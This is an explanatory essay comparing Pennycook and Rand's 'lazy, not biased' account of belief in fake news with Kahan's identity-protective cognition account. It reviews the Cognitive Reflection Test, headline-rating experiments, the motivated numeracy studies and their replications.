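# Lazy or biased? David Rand and Gordon Pennycook on why people believe misinformation

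## Two explanations of why people believe false news

Gordon Pennycook and David G. Rand study why people believe false claims, especially invented news stories about politics. They argue that most people who believe such a story haven't thought about it enough. The main rival explanation, which the Yale law professor Dan Kahan has done most to develop, is that people think about political claims to defend their own side, and that good reasoners are better at it. Getting people to stop and think should help if Pennycook and Rand are right, but it could make things worse if Kahan is right.

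Both researchers now work at Cornell University. Pennycook is an associate professor of psychology and holds the Dorothy and Ariz Mehta faculty leadership fellowship, according to FingerLakes1.com's *Cornell psychologist Gordon Pennycook wins award for misinformation research* (2026). He received his doctorate from the University of Waterloo in 2016 and then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Yale, according to a 2026 speaker biography from the Université du Québec à Montréal. Rand is the Henrietta Johnson Louis Professor and Professor of Information Science, Marketing, and Psychology, according to his Harvard profile. Both were at Yale when they wrote the paper at the centre of the dispute, Pennycook and Rand's *Lazy, not biased* (2019), which appeared online in 2018 before its print publication in the journal *Cognition*.

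The question came out of the 2016 US presidential election, when fake news (fabricated stories presented as real news reports) seemed to be all over social media. One headline that Pennycook and Rand later used in their experiments was "Election Night: Hillary Was Drunk, Got Physical With Mook and Podesta" (Robby Mook and John Podesta ran Hillary Clinton's campaign). They cite Silverman and colleagues, who found that in the last three months of the campaign the top 20 fake stories drew more likes, comments and shares on Facebook than the top 20 real ones. In a later review, *The Psychology of Fake News* (2021), they also cite the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, who estimated that Facebook users shared one set of false stories at least 38 million times over the same three months. Stories favouring Donald Trump accounted for 30 million of those shares.

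Several studies of Twitter, Facebook and web browsing found that fake news sites made up a small part of most people's media use. Pennycook and Rand think it premature to conclude that exposure was minimal, because researchers can record what people share and click on but not what they read as they scroll past. However small the total exposure, some people did believe fake news stories, many of which were quite implausible, and their belief still needs explaining.

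### Intuition, reflection and the price of a ball

Pennycook and Rand approach the problem through dual-process theory, a standard framework in research on reasoning that divides thinking into two kinds. Intuitive thinking (System 1) automatically produces a response to a problem or claim. Analytic thinking (System 2, also called reflection or deliberation) is slow and takes effort. People can use it to check their first response, but they often don't because of the effort, which is why psychologists call them "cognitive misers." The theory doesn't imply that intuitions are always wrong or that careful thought always reaches the right answer.

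The standard illustration is a problem about a bat and a ball. Together they cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Most people immediately think of the answer "10 cents," but it can't be right. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost a dollar more, or $1.10, and the two together would cost $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, and the two together cost 2*x* + 1.00, which has to equal 1.10. So 2*x* = 0.10 and *x* = 0.05. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

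The arithmetic is easy, but many people never do it. Pennycook and Rand cite an earlier study in which 65% of participants answered 10 cents. *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (Kahan, 2013) found that only 13% of 1,750 American adults got the problem right.

The bat-and-ball problem comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a set of three such problems that Shane Frederick published in 2005. In another, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and takes 48 days to cover a lake, and the test-taker must say when it covered half the lake. The answer is day 47, though day 24 is tempting. Some later versions of the test avoid arithmetic. *Why Do People Fall for Fake News?*, a New York Times article by Pennycook and Rand (2019), gives the example of a runner who passes the person in second place and is now second, not first.

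Frederick wanted to measure how readily people stop to examine an answer that already feels right, rather than how well they calculate. Critics have argued that the CRT is just a maths test. Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024), a team that included Frederick and two of the critics, tested this in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*. They gave 4,407 people eight CRT-style problems and eight ordinary maths problems of similar difficulty but with no tempting wrong answer. Scores on the two tests were closely correlated (0.75). Still, the CRT predicted basic numeracy less well than the maths test did, and it was better at predicting nearly everything else the team looked at: beliefs about evolution, religion and the paranormal, choices about risk and delay, and answers to trick questions that involved no maths.

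Meyer and colleagues then told people which problems they had got wrong and let them try again. The average CRT score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of eight, and the new scores behaved more like scores on a maths test, as one would expect if many of the first errors came from not checking. But the second chance made no overall difference to how well the scores predicted people's beliefs, which are what the fake news debate is about. So the CRT is a decent measure of reflection but not a pure one, because people who do well on it are probably both more inclined to stop and think and better at maths.

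### The classical reasoning account

Pennycook and Rand's own position, the classical reasoning account, applies this picture to news almost unchanged. A headline makes a quick impression, and it may feel true because the reader has seen it before or likes the source. Readers who think no further keep that impression, but those who stop to compare the story with what they already know will usually reject it if it is implausible. On this account, analytic thinking generally makes beliefs more accurate, including on political matters, and people who fall for fake news mostly did not stop to make that comparison.

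In their newspaper article, Pennycook and Rand call this being "mentally lazy", and they suspect that social media make it worse because people skim news there or merely glance at it. Pennycook was still arguing for this view in October 2025, under the name "unthinkingness", in the Mindscape podcast episode *Gordon Pennycook on unthinkingness, conspiracies, and what to do about them*.

A fair amount of evidence supported the account before anyone tested it on fake news. More analytic people tend to be less superstitious, to believe fewer conspiracy theories, and to be less impressed by meaningless sentences that sound deep, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". But most of those topics lie outside party politics, so it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for news about Clinton and Trump.

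Pennycook and Rand also acknowledge in their review that reflection can only draw on what a person already knows. Someone who has spent years hearing from partisan media that climate change is a hoax may think hard about a new claim and still reach the wrong conclusion, without any bias in their reasoning.

### Kahan's account

Kahan starts from a different puzzle, which is why American conservatives and liberals disagree fiercely about questions of fact, such as whether human activity is warming the planet or whether gun control reduces crime, when the answers have no logical connection to either side's values. He explains this by motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether it serves some goal other than accuracy. Here the goal is to protect one's standing in a group one values. Kahan calls this form identity-protective cognition and thinks it is unconscious, so the people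 who do it aren't lying about what they believe.

His argument is about what people stand to gain or lose by holding a belief. If a woman in a solidly Republican town is wrong about climate change, her mistake doesn't alter the risk to herself or to anyone she cares about, because she is only one consumer and one voter among millions. But if she adopts a view that her friends and family reject, they may decide that she is stupid or can't be trusted, and she relies on them for company, support and perhaps her living. It is therefore in her own interest to believe what the people around her believe. A liberal who comes across good evidence that engineers can safely bury nuclear waste is in the same position.

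On this view, the partisan's reasoning serves her needs, so she isn't making a mistake in any ordinary sense. The harm falls on the public as a whole, which can't agree on facts that affect everyone's safety because so many people are individually better off not settling them.

Kahan expects careful thinkers to be more susceptible to the pull of their group. People who go by gut feeling can fit in by copying those around them, but people who are good at effortful reasoning can also fight off counterarguments, make sense of complicated data, and work out where their side ought to stand on a technical issue that hardly anyone has discussed yet. They are also quicker to see when evidence is bad for the group, which gives them more to defend against. Analytic thinking should then drive the two sides further apart, a claim Pennycook and Rand call motivated System 2 reasoning. In *Misconceptions,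 Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan (2017) wrote that on the issues that provoke identity-protective cognition, the people most adept at avoiding misconceptions of science are the most polarized. Experiments on climate change and gun control supported him.

In a short paper for a December 2017 workshop, Kahan contrasts two views of the audience for fake news (Annenberg School for Communication, *Understanding and Addressing the Disinformation Ecosystem*, 2017, starting on p. 51). One is a "credulous public" that believes whatever misinformation political and economic interests produce and the media pass along. The other is a "motivated public" that seeks out claims that support what its own groups already believe, which gives people who profit from conflict an opportunity to supply them. Kahan thinks the second view is much more accurate. He cites Allcott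 and Gentzkow's finding that people were much more likely to report having read and agreed with fake stories that suited their preferred candidate, and he concludes that reading such stories was a consequence of voting preferences, not a cause.

That finding supports Kahan's view less strongly than he claims. A Trump supporter already thinks badly of Clinton, so a negative story about her will seem more plausible to him than to her supporters, even if he isn't trying to defend anything. Pennycook and Rand's inattentive reader also doesn't quite fit either of Kahan's publics, because he is credulous mainly from not looking closely and could judge the news better if he did.

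It is also unclear how widely the argument about social standing applies. Views on climate change or guns have become badges of group membership, but a made-up story about Clinton's behaviour on election night has not become one on the day it appears, and a Trump supporter who dismisses it probably won't lose friends. Kahan himself says the most important gap in the research is how particular factual claims become badges of identity. He could be right about climate and guns and still explain little about the average fake headline. Pennycook and Rand hold roughly this view. They accept Kahan's findings as reliable and grant that both camps explain part of the problem, but they think it is the exception for reasoning to go wrong in the way he describes.

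### Where the two accounts disagree about headlines

In the usual experiment, people read true and false headlines and rate how accurate each one seems. Researchers then compute two quantities that are easy to confuse.

Truth discernment is a reader's average rating of true headlines minus their average rating of false ones. On a scale from 1 to 4, a reader who gives true headlines 3.0 on average and false ones 2.0 has a discernment of 1.0. A reader who believes everything and a reader who believes nothing both score zero, because neither rates true headlines higher than false ones.

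Concordant headlines favour the reader's own political side, and discordant ones go against it. A reader shows partisan bias if she rates concordant headlines as more accurate than discordant ones, whether they are true or false. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* defines this bias as the effect of political concordance on overall belief, meaning belief in true and false items together.

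A reader can have strong partisan bias and still have good discernment. Suppose she adds half a point to her rating of every headline that flatters her party, and half the true headlines and half the false ones do so. Her partisan bias goes up by half a point, but her discernment doesn't change, because her average ratings for true and false headlines rise by the same amount. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* treats partisan bias and poor discernment as separate reasons for believing a falsehood, and adds a third, a general readiness to accept claims as true. So evidence that partisans prefer their own side's stories, which nobody in this dispute denies, doesn't establish that partisanship stops them from telling true stories from false ones.

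Both accounts predict the same response to many headlines. Suppose a Clinton supporter with a high CRT score reads that Clinton was drunk on election night. Both accounts predict that she will reject the story, one because it is false and the other because it attacks her candidate. Both also predict that she will accept a true story that helps Clinton. Their predictions differ only when a story is false but favors the reader's side, or true but hurts it. Pennycook and Rand concentrate on the first case, the concordant false headline. One of theirs, for Clinton supporters, was "Pennsylvania Federal Court Grants Legal Authority to REMOVE TRUMP After Russian Meddling". Many of those readers would have liked it to be true.

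A test on such headlines bears on what reflection does, and less directly on partisanship as a whole, since people could favour their own side on gut feeling alone. The two accounts make opposite predictions about reflection. If motivated System 2 reasoning is at work, people with higher CRT scores will use their skill to defend a story that favours their side, and will believe it more than people with lower scores do. If the classical account is right, they will notice that the story is implausible and believe it less, whichever party it flatters.

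## How analytic thinking affects judgements of headlines

Pennycook and Rand ran their first test in January 2017, two weeks before Trump took office. They recruited 802 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them 30 headlines in the form of Facebook posts. Fifteen were true stories from mainstream outlets, and fifteen were false ones that the fact-checking site Snopes had covered. Each set had five headlines that favoured Democrats, five that favoured Republicans and five with no political content, such as a claim that Iceland pays immigrants to marry Icelandic women.

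Participants rated each headline's accuracy from 1 to 4 and said whether they would share it. They then took a seven-item CRT, with reworded versions of the three original problems and four problems that need no arithmetic. They also had to choose between Clinton and Trump, and their choice determined which headlines counted as concordant for them. Study 2, in the summer of 2017, repeated the procedure with 2,644 workers and 24 political headlines, 11 of them new.

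In both studies, people with higher CRT scores were better at telling true headlines from false ones. The correlation between CRT score and truth discernment was .27 in Study 1 and .22 in Study 2, and adjusting for age, gender, education and conservatism reduced it only a little. Squaring these correlations shows that CRT scores account for about 7% and 5% of the variation in discernment. Pennycook and Rand say the effects are modest but typical of research on individual differences.

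The two accounts make different predictions about concordant false headlines, though. The table gives the correlation between CRT score and rated accuracy for each kind of political headline.

| Headlines | Clinton supporters, Study 1 | Trump supporters, Study 1 | Clinton supporters, Study 2 | Trump supporters, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordant, false | −.25 | −.08 (not significant) | −.20 | −.14 |
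| Discordant, false | −.16 | −.12 | −.21 | −.17 |
| Concordant, true | .13 | .16 | .08 | .04 (not significant) |
| Discordant, true | −.03 (not significant) | .15 | .04 (not significant) | −.01 (not significant) |

Motivated System 2 reasoning predicts positive numbers in the first row, but all four are negative. The evidence is weakest for Trump supporters in Study 1, where the true effect could easily be zero, but that result doesn't support Kahan's prediction either. The true headlines matter too, because people who distrusted all news would also reject false stories. Higher scorers didn't simply distrust all news. If anything, they believed true headlines slightly more, although this effect is inconsistent.

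Random clicking and prior exposure to the stories also fail to explain the correlation between CRT scores and discernment. Participants who clicked at random would do badly on both the CRT and the headlines, but Pennycook and Rand found a similar result when they counted only the tempting wrong answers on the CRT, which random clicking wouldn't reliably produce. When they excluded headlines that people said they had seen, the correlation in Study 1 was still .24.

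Pennycook and Rand preregistered the main correlations in Study 1, meaning that they published their plan before collecting the data. They departed from the plan by using the full four-point accuracy scale instead of splitting answers into accurate and inaccurate, but this made no difference to the results. The discernment analyses in Study 1 were post hoc, including one showing that people discerned better among concordant headlines than discordant ones. Study 2 reused the control groups from five fact-checking experiments, so its analysis wasn't preregistered either, though it followed the same approach as Study 1.

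Higher scorers were less willing to share false headlines, but also less willing to share true ones. Among Clinton supporters in Study 2, for instance, the correlation between score and willingness to share was −.24 for both false and true Republican headlines. Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, found a similar pattern with headlines about the pandemic. Higher scorers believed fewer of the false headlines and were less inclined to share either kind, though the difference in sharing was somewhat larger for the false ones.

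### Plausibility and partisanship

In Study 3, Pennycook and Rand examined what the reflective participants were responding to in the 44 political headlines from the first two studies. For each headline, they calculated how CRT scores correlated with belief in it, separately for Clinton and Trump supporters. A different group of people had already rated how likely each headline was to be true and which party it would favour.

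People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) tended to believe implausible headlines less than lower scorers did, and plausible headlines more. Across headlines, the correlation between plausibility and the effect of CRT score on belief was .80 for Clinton supporters and .82 for Trump supporters. The effect of CRT score was not significantly related to which party a headline favoured in either group.

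This is good evidence for the classical account because the two theories differ on which ratings of the headlines should matter. If reflective people used their reasoning to defend their side, the correlations should be most positive for the headlines that flattered their side most. Instead, reflective people seem to have judged whether the event was likely to have happened.

However, Study 3 was post hoc and included few highly plausible headlines. Among headlines above the midpoint of the plausibility scale, the relationship was much weaker (.30) and not statistically significant. An appendix also gives Kahan slight support. When Pennycook and Rand analysed individual ratings instead of averages, higher CRT scores were associated with slightly more belief in headlines that favoured Republicans among Trump supporters. This interaction was statistically significant, but only about a quarter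 of the size of the interaction with plausibility.

The plausibility ratings came from people who supported the same candidate as the participants, so they already reflect what Trump or Clinton supporters find easy to believe. We therefore can't tell from this analysis whether partisanship shaped their sense of what is plausible.

In the paper, Pennycook and Rand credit Kahan with another reservation. People scrolling through Facebook aren't asked to rate the accuracy of every post, so asking them to do so in a study may make them more objective than they would otherwise be.

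### Does thinking cause the improvement?

People who do well on the CRT differ from others in many ways, and any of those differences might help them judge news. To find out whether thinking itself helps, researchers have to vary how much people think. Bago, Rand and Pennycook did this in *Fake news, fast and slow* (2020) by asking people about each headline twice.

Each of the 1,012 participants judged 16 political headlines, half of them true. One group answered twice. For the first answer, they had seven seconds to say whether a headline accurately described a real event. Meanwhile they had to remember a pattern of five dots in a four-by-four grid, which occupied the working memory that deliberate reasoning needs. They then saw the same headline again, with no time limit and no dots, and gave a final answer. A comparison group answered only once and took as long as they liked.

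People got better at telling true headlines from false ones when they had time to think (b = 0.36 for the interaction between a headline's truth and whether the answer was first or final). Nearly all of the improvement came from false headlines. The coefficients imply that the odds of calling a false headline accurate fell by roughly a third, while belief in true headlines hardly changed. An earlier round with 623 people and non-political headlines produced a similar improvement.

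In their first answers, participants rated headlines that fit their politics as more accurate than headlines that didn't, and the gap was about the same after deliberation (b = 0.004, with a confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.17). This is evidence against motivated System 2 reasoning, which predicts that deliberation widens the gap. Deliberation helped people correct many mistakes about false stories, but it didn't make them any less partisan.

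People in the comparison group, who saw each headline once, told true headlines from false ones better than people answering under time pressure. This suggests that the benefit of more time didn't come only from people taking a repeated question as a sign that their first answer was wrong. The comparison group was also more willing to accept true headlines that went against their own side, which is the opposite of what Kahan's account predicts. Some of the benefit may still have come from having time to read rather than to reflect, because the seven-second limit was the average time that people in a pilot needed to read a headline, and slower readers may not have finished.

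Bago and colleagues also gave their participants the CRT. Higher scorers were better at telling true headlines from false ones in both their first and final answers. Their advantage grew when they had time to think, so deliberation explains part of it. The advantage in their first answers, when they had little chance to deliberate, may reflect better knowledge or intuitions.

### Slanted news, real tweets and other countries

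Fabricated stories are often so silly that even a clever, motivated partisan would struggle to defend them. Kahan's account might fit hyperpartisan news better, since it covers real events in a misleading, heavily slanted way. *Beyond "fake news"* (Ross, Rand and Pennycook, 2021) tested this on 1,973 Americans. About half came from Mechanical Turk and half from Lucid, a survey company whose sample matched the national population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. Participants saw ten true, ten false and ten hyperpartisan headlines, one of which began "Trump Says Stupid Things On Fox". Some judged whether each headline described a real event accurately and without bias, and others said whether they would share it.

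People with higher CRT scores never believed hyperpartisan headlines that fit their politics significantly more than people with lower scores did. Among Republicans, higher scores correlated with less belief (−.21 on Mechanical Turk and −.20 on Lucid), and among Democrats there was no clear relationship (−.04 and −.10). Ross and colleagues also measured how well people distinguished true headlines from hyperpartisan ones. People with higher CRT scores did this better in all eight comparisons, which covered both parties, both samples and both kinds of slant. The correlations ranged from .08 to .38, and seven were significant.

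The results were generally weaker on Lucid, whose sample was more representative than Mechanical Turk's. Among Republicans, the correlation between scores and belief in false headlines that favoured their party was −.35 on Mechanical Turk, but −.11 and not significant on Lucid. Scores on Lucid were lower and varied less, which makes correlations harder to detect, so it's unclear how much the weaker results are due to the sample being more representative.

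Republicans on Mechanical Turk also came close to what Kahan predicts. The higher their CRT scores, the more they believed true headlines that favoured Republicans (.22) and the less they believed true headlines that favoured Democrats (−.21). On Lucid the pattern was weak and not significant. Ross and colleagues say these results fit motivated System 2 reasoning, though only for Republicans. Even so, more reflective Republicans were better at telling true headlines that favoured Democrats from false ones, because belief in the false ones fell even more as CRT scores rose.

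A large meta-analysis makes it less likely that this result is specific to one sample. *Susceptibility to Online Misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled 256,337 judgements by 11,561 people in 31 experiments. More analytic people were better at telling true headlines from false ones, and were also more inclined to call any headline false. But they tended to show a stronger partisan bias, according to a summary on idw, a German science news service. That supports part of what Kahan says, and seems to conflict with Bago and colleagues' finding that extra thinking didn't widen the partisan gap. Both findings can be true if analytic people bring firmer political views or more political knowledge to a headline, so that the difference exists before they start thinking about it.

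In all of these experiments, people judged headlines that a researcher had chosen. Mosleh, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive reflection correlates with behavior on Twitter*, instead looked at what people did on their own Twitter accounts. They gave the CRT to 1,901 users, mostly from Britain, the United States and a few other countries, and collected their public tweets. To measure news quality, they used trustworthiness ratings that professional fact-checkers had already given to 60 websites. Of the users, 728 had tweeted at least one link to these sites.

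People with higher CRT scores shared links from more trustworthy sources, but the relationship was small (β = 0.078). For example, they were more likely to retweet the BBC and less likely to retweet the Daily Mail. Mosleh and colleagues also found that higher scorers were more likely to tweet any links to these news sites. This is odd, given how reluctant higher scorers were to share true headlines in the surveys. Perhaps they are more willing to share news they find themselves than headlines someone else shows them. The study didn't test whether people shared false stories that suited their own party, so it mainly shows that the CRT predicts some behaviour outside surveys.

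The link also appears outside the United States. Arechar, Allen and colleagues (2023) recruited 34,286 social media users for *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*. Of these, 8,527 rated the accuracy of ten true and ten false headlines about COVID-19. Higher CRT scores were associated with better discernment in every country, with a pooled estimate of b = 0.034 per standard deviation of CRT score.

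In that study, the importance people placed on sharing only accurate content was a somewhat stronger predictor than analytic thinking (coefficient 0.049), and so was valuing democracy (0.045). These comparisons were post hoc, since the team had preregistered only the CRT out of 20 individual differences. Still, they suggest that caring about accuracy matters alongside analytic thinking, and a theory based only on failures of thought leaves this out.

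### Is "lazy" the right word?

Calling people who fall for false stories "lazy" implies that they could have done better if they had tried, which goes beyond saying that reflective people judge news better. Pennycook told PsyPost that those who fell for fake news were "just being lazy cognitively" and that a bit more effort might go a long way. But a low CRT score could equally come from trying hard and getting the problems wrong.

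Kristy Martire, a psychologist at the University of New South Wales, has made this objection in two papers. *Limited not lazy* (Martire, Growns and colleagues, 2020) pooled seven studies in which 746 people assessed forensic evidence, such as an expert's report on a footprint. It compared the 125 people who strongly believed at least one of three claims (that the earth is flat, that global warming is a hoax, or that vaccines are harmful and someone is covering it up) with the 621 who rejected all three. If the believers were too lazy to analyse what they read, they should have found good and bad evidence equally persuasive.

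On a scale from 0 to 100, believers rated strong evidence 82 on average and weak evidence 56, while the others rated them 80 and 47. Believers noticed the difference in quality but were more easily persuaded overall, so Martire and colleagues concluded that they were willing to weigh evidence but lacked skill at it.

The studies refute only a rather extreme version of laziness. Someone can read a forensic report carefully when a researcher asks them to and still only glance at a Facebook headline. The gap between strong and weak evidence was also smaller among believers (26 points against 33), although the difference wasn't significant. The studies didn't include the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT).

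The second paper, *Thinking false and slow* (Martire, Robson and colleagues, 2023), examines the CRT directly and is more damaging. It compared 162 believers in the same three claims with 502 non-believers. As in earlier research, believers scored lower, averaging 3.4 correct answers out of seven against 4.4 for non-believers. But they took longer over the test, typically 183 seconds against 144, and were less likely to say that an answer had "jumped out" at them.

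Martire and colleagues then looked at the kinds of mistakes people made. Someone who doesn't bother to check should mostly give the tempting wrong answer, such as 10 cents for the ball, while someone who tries and fails might say 15 cents or some other amount. Believers gave more tempting wrong answers in total, but these made up 73% of their errors, about the same as the 70% for non-believers. If believers were "lazy" in the obvious sense, both the times and the mix of errors should have been different.

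The study has limitations too. Response times include reading time, so a slow response can come from someone who read slowly and then accepted the first answer that came to mind. Most of the believers (124 of 162) held that global warming is a hoax. Kahan thinks people adopt this kind of belief for the sake of their group, so these believers may not resemble people who believe a random fake headline. Martire and colleagues also accept that their believers might be lazy about vaccines or climate change even if they weren't lazy about maths puzzles.

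Pennycook and Rand had anticipated part of the objection in 2019. They replied that the CRT still predicts religious belief, moral judgements and other things after researchers account for numeracy and general cognitive ability. But they granted that numeracy plays a part, and they left open for future work whether the inclination to think itself improves judgements of news. They wrote that their results link analytic thinking to discernment regardless of whether inclination or ability matters more. This is a fair defence of the findings, but it doesn't justify the word "lazy" in the paper's title.

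Asking people how much they like to think measures willingness more directly. In the 16-country study, a self-reported preference for analytic thinking predicted discernment about as well as the CRT did (0.037 against 0.034), with education held constant. However, *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents*, a recent paper reviewing this literature, cites work in which a related measure, the need for cognition, had limited or inconsistent links with susceptibility once general cognitive ability was taken into account. A lack of schooling probably doesn't explain why people fall for misinformation, since the Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled?* reports that in the meta-analysis people with more education fell for it as often as people with less.

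The experiment by Bago and colleagues is the best evidence that effort matters, because the same people with the same abilities did better when they had a chance to think. But it prevented people from thinking, so it doesn't show why they don't think when they are free to. They may be lazy, distracted, in a hurry or indifferent to whether a post is true. In any of these cases, a reminder or a pause might help. If the problem is mostly a lack of skill, as Martire and colleagues believe, people would need to learn how to judge evidence, and telling them to slow down would help much less.

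## How far partisanship shapes belief

Kahan's own evidence comes from experiments on issues that already divide the parties, such as climate change or gun control, rather than from fake headlines. People assess evidence on one of these issues, and he checks whether their politics affects how they assess it.

In his 2013 experiment, Kahan gave 1,750 American adults the three original CRT problems, then asked them to rate from 1 to 6 how strongly they agreed that the test was good evidence of how reflective and open-minded someone is. One group learned only that psychologists believe it is. A second group also read that, in a recent study, people who accept the evidence for climate change had scored higher than people who reject it. A third group read instead that those who reject it had scored higher.

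People on the left and the right both rated the test higher when the reported results favoured their side, and to about the same extent. When nobody mentioned climate change, both groups gave it an average rating of 3.0. Among those who read that climate sceptics had done worse, the left rated it 3.5 and the right 2.4. Among those who read that sceptics had done better, the left rated it 2.6 and the right 3.1.

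Kahan's theory also predicts that more reflective people will be more divided by party, and in one of the two groups they were. Among people who read that sceptics had done better, the gap between liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans in the chance of calling the test valid was 28 percentage points wider for those with two correct CRT answers than for those with none, with a margin of error of 19. Among people who read that sceptics had done worse, it was only 8 points wider, which wasn't significant. Kahan suggests that most people have heard climate sceptics called closed-minded, but the opposite charge was unfamiliar and the wording dense, so less reflective people may have missed the point. That explanation is reasonable, but he hadn't predicted the difference between the groups.

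### Skin cream and gun control

The better-known evidence comes from a harder task. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested 1,111 American adults on numeracy, meaning skill and care in using numbers, with a set of problems that included the CRT. Each person then saw a small table of results from an invented study. For some, the study was about a cream for skin rashes. For others, it was about cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives the numbers for one version:

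| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

The cities with a ban did better than those without. Crime fell in 75 of the 298 cities with a ban (25%) and in only 21 of the 128 without one (16%). At a glance, the ban seems to have backfired, because crime rose in 223 cities with a ban, far more than the 75 where it fell, and more than the 107 cities without a ban where it rose. But the table contains many more cities with a ban than without, so the counts have to be compared as percentages.

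Kahan and his colleagues reversed the right answer for both topics by swapping the column headings. A quick look at the table therefore always suggested the wrong conclusion, and half the time that conclusion suited the reader's politics.

Overall, 59% of participants got the problem wrong. More numerate people did better on the skin cream version, and politics made no meaningful difference. On the gun version, numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited people's politics. In that case, conservative Republicans with seven correct answers on the numeracy test were 21 percentage points more likely to solve the problem than those with three, and the difference for liberal Democrats was 32 points. When the right answer was unwelcome, the differences were only 3 and 11 points, and neither was clearly different from zero. As a result, a welcome answer raised partisans' chance of solving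 the problem by 45 points among the more numerate, compared with 25 points among the less numerate.

Kahan and colleagues' explanation is that people think harder when they dislike their first impression. If a numerate Democrat glances at the table and thinks the ban failed, she doesn't like that conclusion, so she works through the numbers and finds the mistake. If her first impression is that the ban worked, she stops there. On this explanation, numerate people who get the answer wrong haven't thought hard enough, which is close to what Pennycook and Rand say about people who believe fake news, but Kahan thinks partisanship determines when they stop thinking.

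### Does the numeracy effect replicate?

The first well-known challenge to Kahan's effect was weak. In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) gave 76 Brown University undergraduates several problems each, on topics including gun control, affirmative action and police training. The students did better when the right answer suited their politics, but the more numerate ones weren't more biased. Ballarini and Sloman reported in the abstract that they had failed to replicate Kahan's effect.

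Kahan objected that the study couldn't have found the effect even if it existed. Only 1% of the students called themselves conservative, and the main analysis used 55 people. He asked for a correction, and the statistician Andrew Gelman published the emails on his blog as *Failure of failure to replicate*. Ballarini agreed that they should have used a word other than "replication". Sloman at first agreed that they hadn't failed to replicate any specific study of Kahan's and could have had a bigger sample with more conservatives. But he said the results had left him with less faith in Kahan's general rule. He later stood by the claim of a failed replication and conceded only that they could have called it "conceptual".

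Gelman and the psychologist Mark Brandt both sided with Kahan on the wording. On Kahan's project website, Brandt (2017) pointed out that giving each student several problems helps to compare the problems with one another, but does little to help compare liberals with conservatives or numerate people with less numerate ones. The study had too few participants for those comparisons. Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters also reported a successful replication of their own in *Rumors of the "Non-Replication" of the "Motivated Numeracy Effect" are Greatly Exaggerated*.

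Kahan was right about this study, but later ones were harder to dismiss. A preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues, published in *Cognition* in 2021, confirmed that people do worse when the table is about a politically charged topic, but did not clearly support the claim that numerate people are more biased. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) class the results of this replication and two other studies as mixed. They also list six failures to replicate, including Ballarini and Sloman's, and one independent success, in Australia.

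Kahan had argued that a fair test needs a large sample of typical Americans, so Stagnaro and his co-authors recruited 2,355 people from AmeriSpeak, a panel that represents the US population. One of the original authors agreed that the panel was representative enough. Stagnaro's team used the original numbers and randomly assigned each person one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

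People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics. But numeracy helped just as much when the answer was unwelcome (a coefficient of 0.110) as when it was welcome (0.111). On gun control, the original topic, politics made a difference of 19 points among people with below-average numeracy and only 2 points among the rest. This is the opposite of Kahan's pattern, though the contrast wasn't statistically significant. The tax question came closest to his pattern, but that result wasn't significant either.

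Rand has a stake in this dispute, but the team preregistered the study and met Kahan's own conditions for a fair test. The study is much better evidence than the original experiment on whether numeracy makes people more partisan, and it suggests that numeracy doesn't. The team also found that partisanship affects how people read evidence, which is the less surprising half of Kahan's claim.

### Political motive or prior belief?

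Even the remaining partisan effect may not come from a wish to defend one's side. In a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argued that experiments like Kahan's don't separate political motives from prior beliefs, or what people thought likely before they saw the evidence.

Suppose a Democrat believes, from everything she has read, that gun bans reduce crime. If a table seems to show the opposite, she may suspect that she has misread it and look again. She would do the same if a table seemed to show that smoking prevents cancer, which is not a partisan question. A Republican with the opposite belief about guns would look twice at the opposite table. The results would look just like political bias, and numerate people would look the most biased because they are better at finding the mistake when they check. The same argument applies to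 the 2013 experiment, since someone who already thinks climate sceptics are careless has some reason to doubt a test on which sceptics do well.

In three studies, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand measured and adjusted for people's prior beliefs. Political identity still affected people's reasoning, but the effect was no stronger among better reasoners. The effect of prior beliefs, however, tended to be stronger among better reasoners.

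An unexpected result in Kahan's gun experiment also fits this argument. People with average politics and numeracy were 26 points more likely to solve the problem when the right answer was that crime had increased. Kahan and his colleagues suggested that many people across the political spectrum already thought a ban wouldn't work. If so, a belief shared by both sides, rather than party loyalty, changed how people read the table.

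Prior beliefs don't seem to explain everything, though. When Stagnaro and colleagues adjusted for them, the effect of political identity fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points. Some of the remaining effect could still come from prior beliefs that the survey measured badly. But the adjustment could also remove too much, because a Democrat may have formed her view of gun bans by going along with her friends. And the participants only had to say what the table showed, which they could do without believing it, so their prior beliefs were a good reason to check a surprising result but didn't make a wrong reading correct.

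The bias seems to depend on how hard the evidence is to read. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which some people saw a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affected support for Islamic extremism, and others saw one about skin cream. In the first experiment, 974 people in Britain saw their table twice, the second time with instructions for working out the answer, which reduced the bias only slightly. In the second, the researchers added the percentages to the table, and the bias shrank substantially.

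Most people seem willing to accept an unwelcome result if they can see it clearly. This is a problem for a theory in which people are determined to protect their side, though Kahan could reply that motivated reasoning requires some ambiguity. Real political evidence is usually more ambiguous than a table that gives the percentages.

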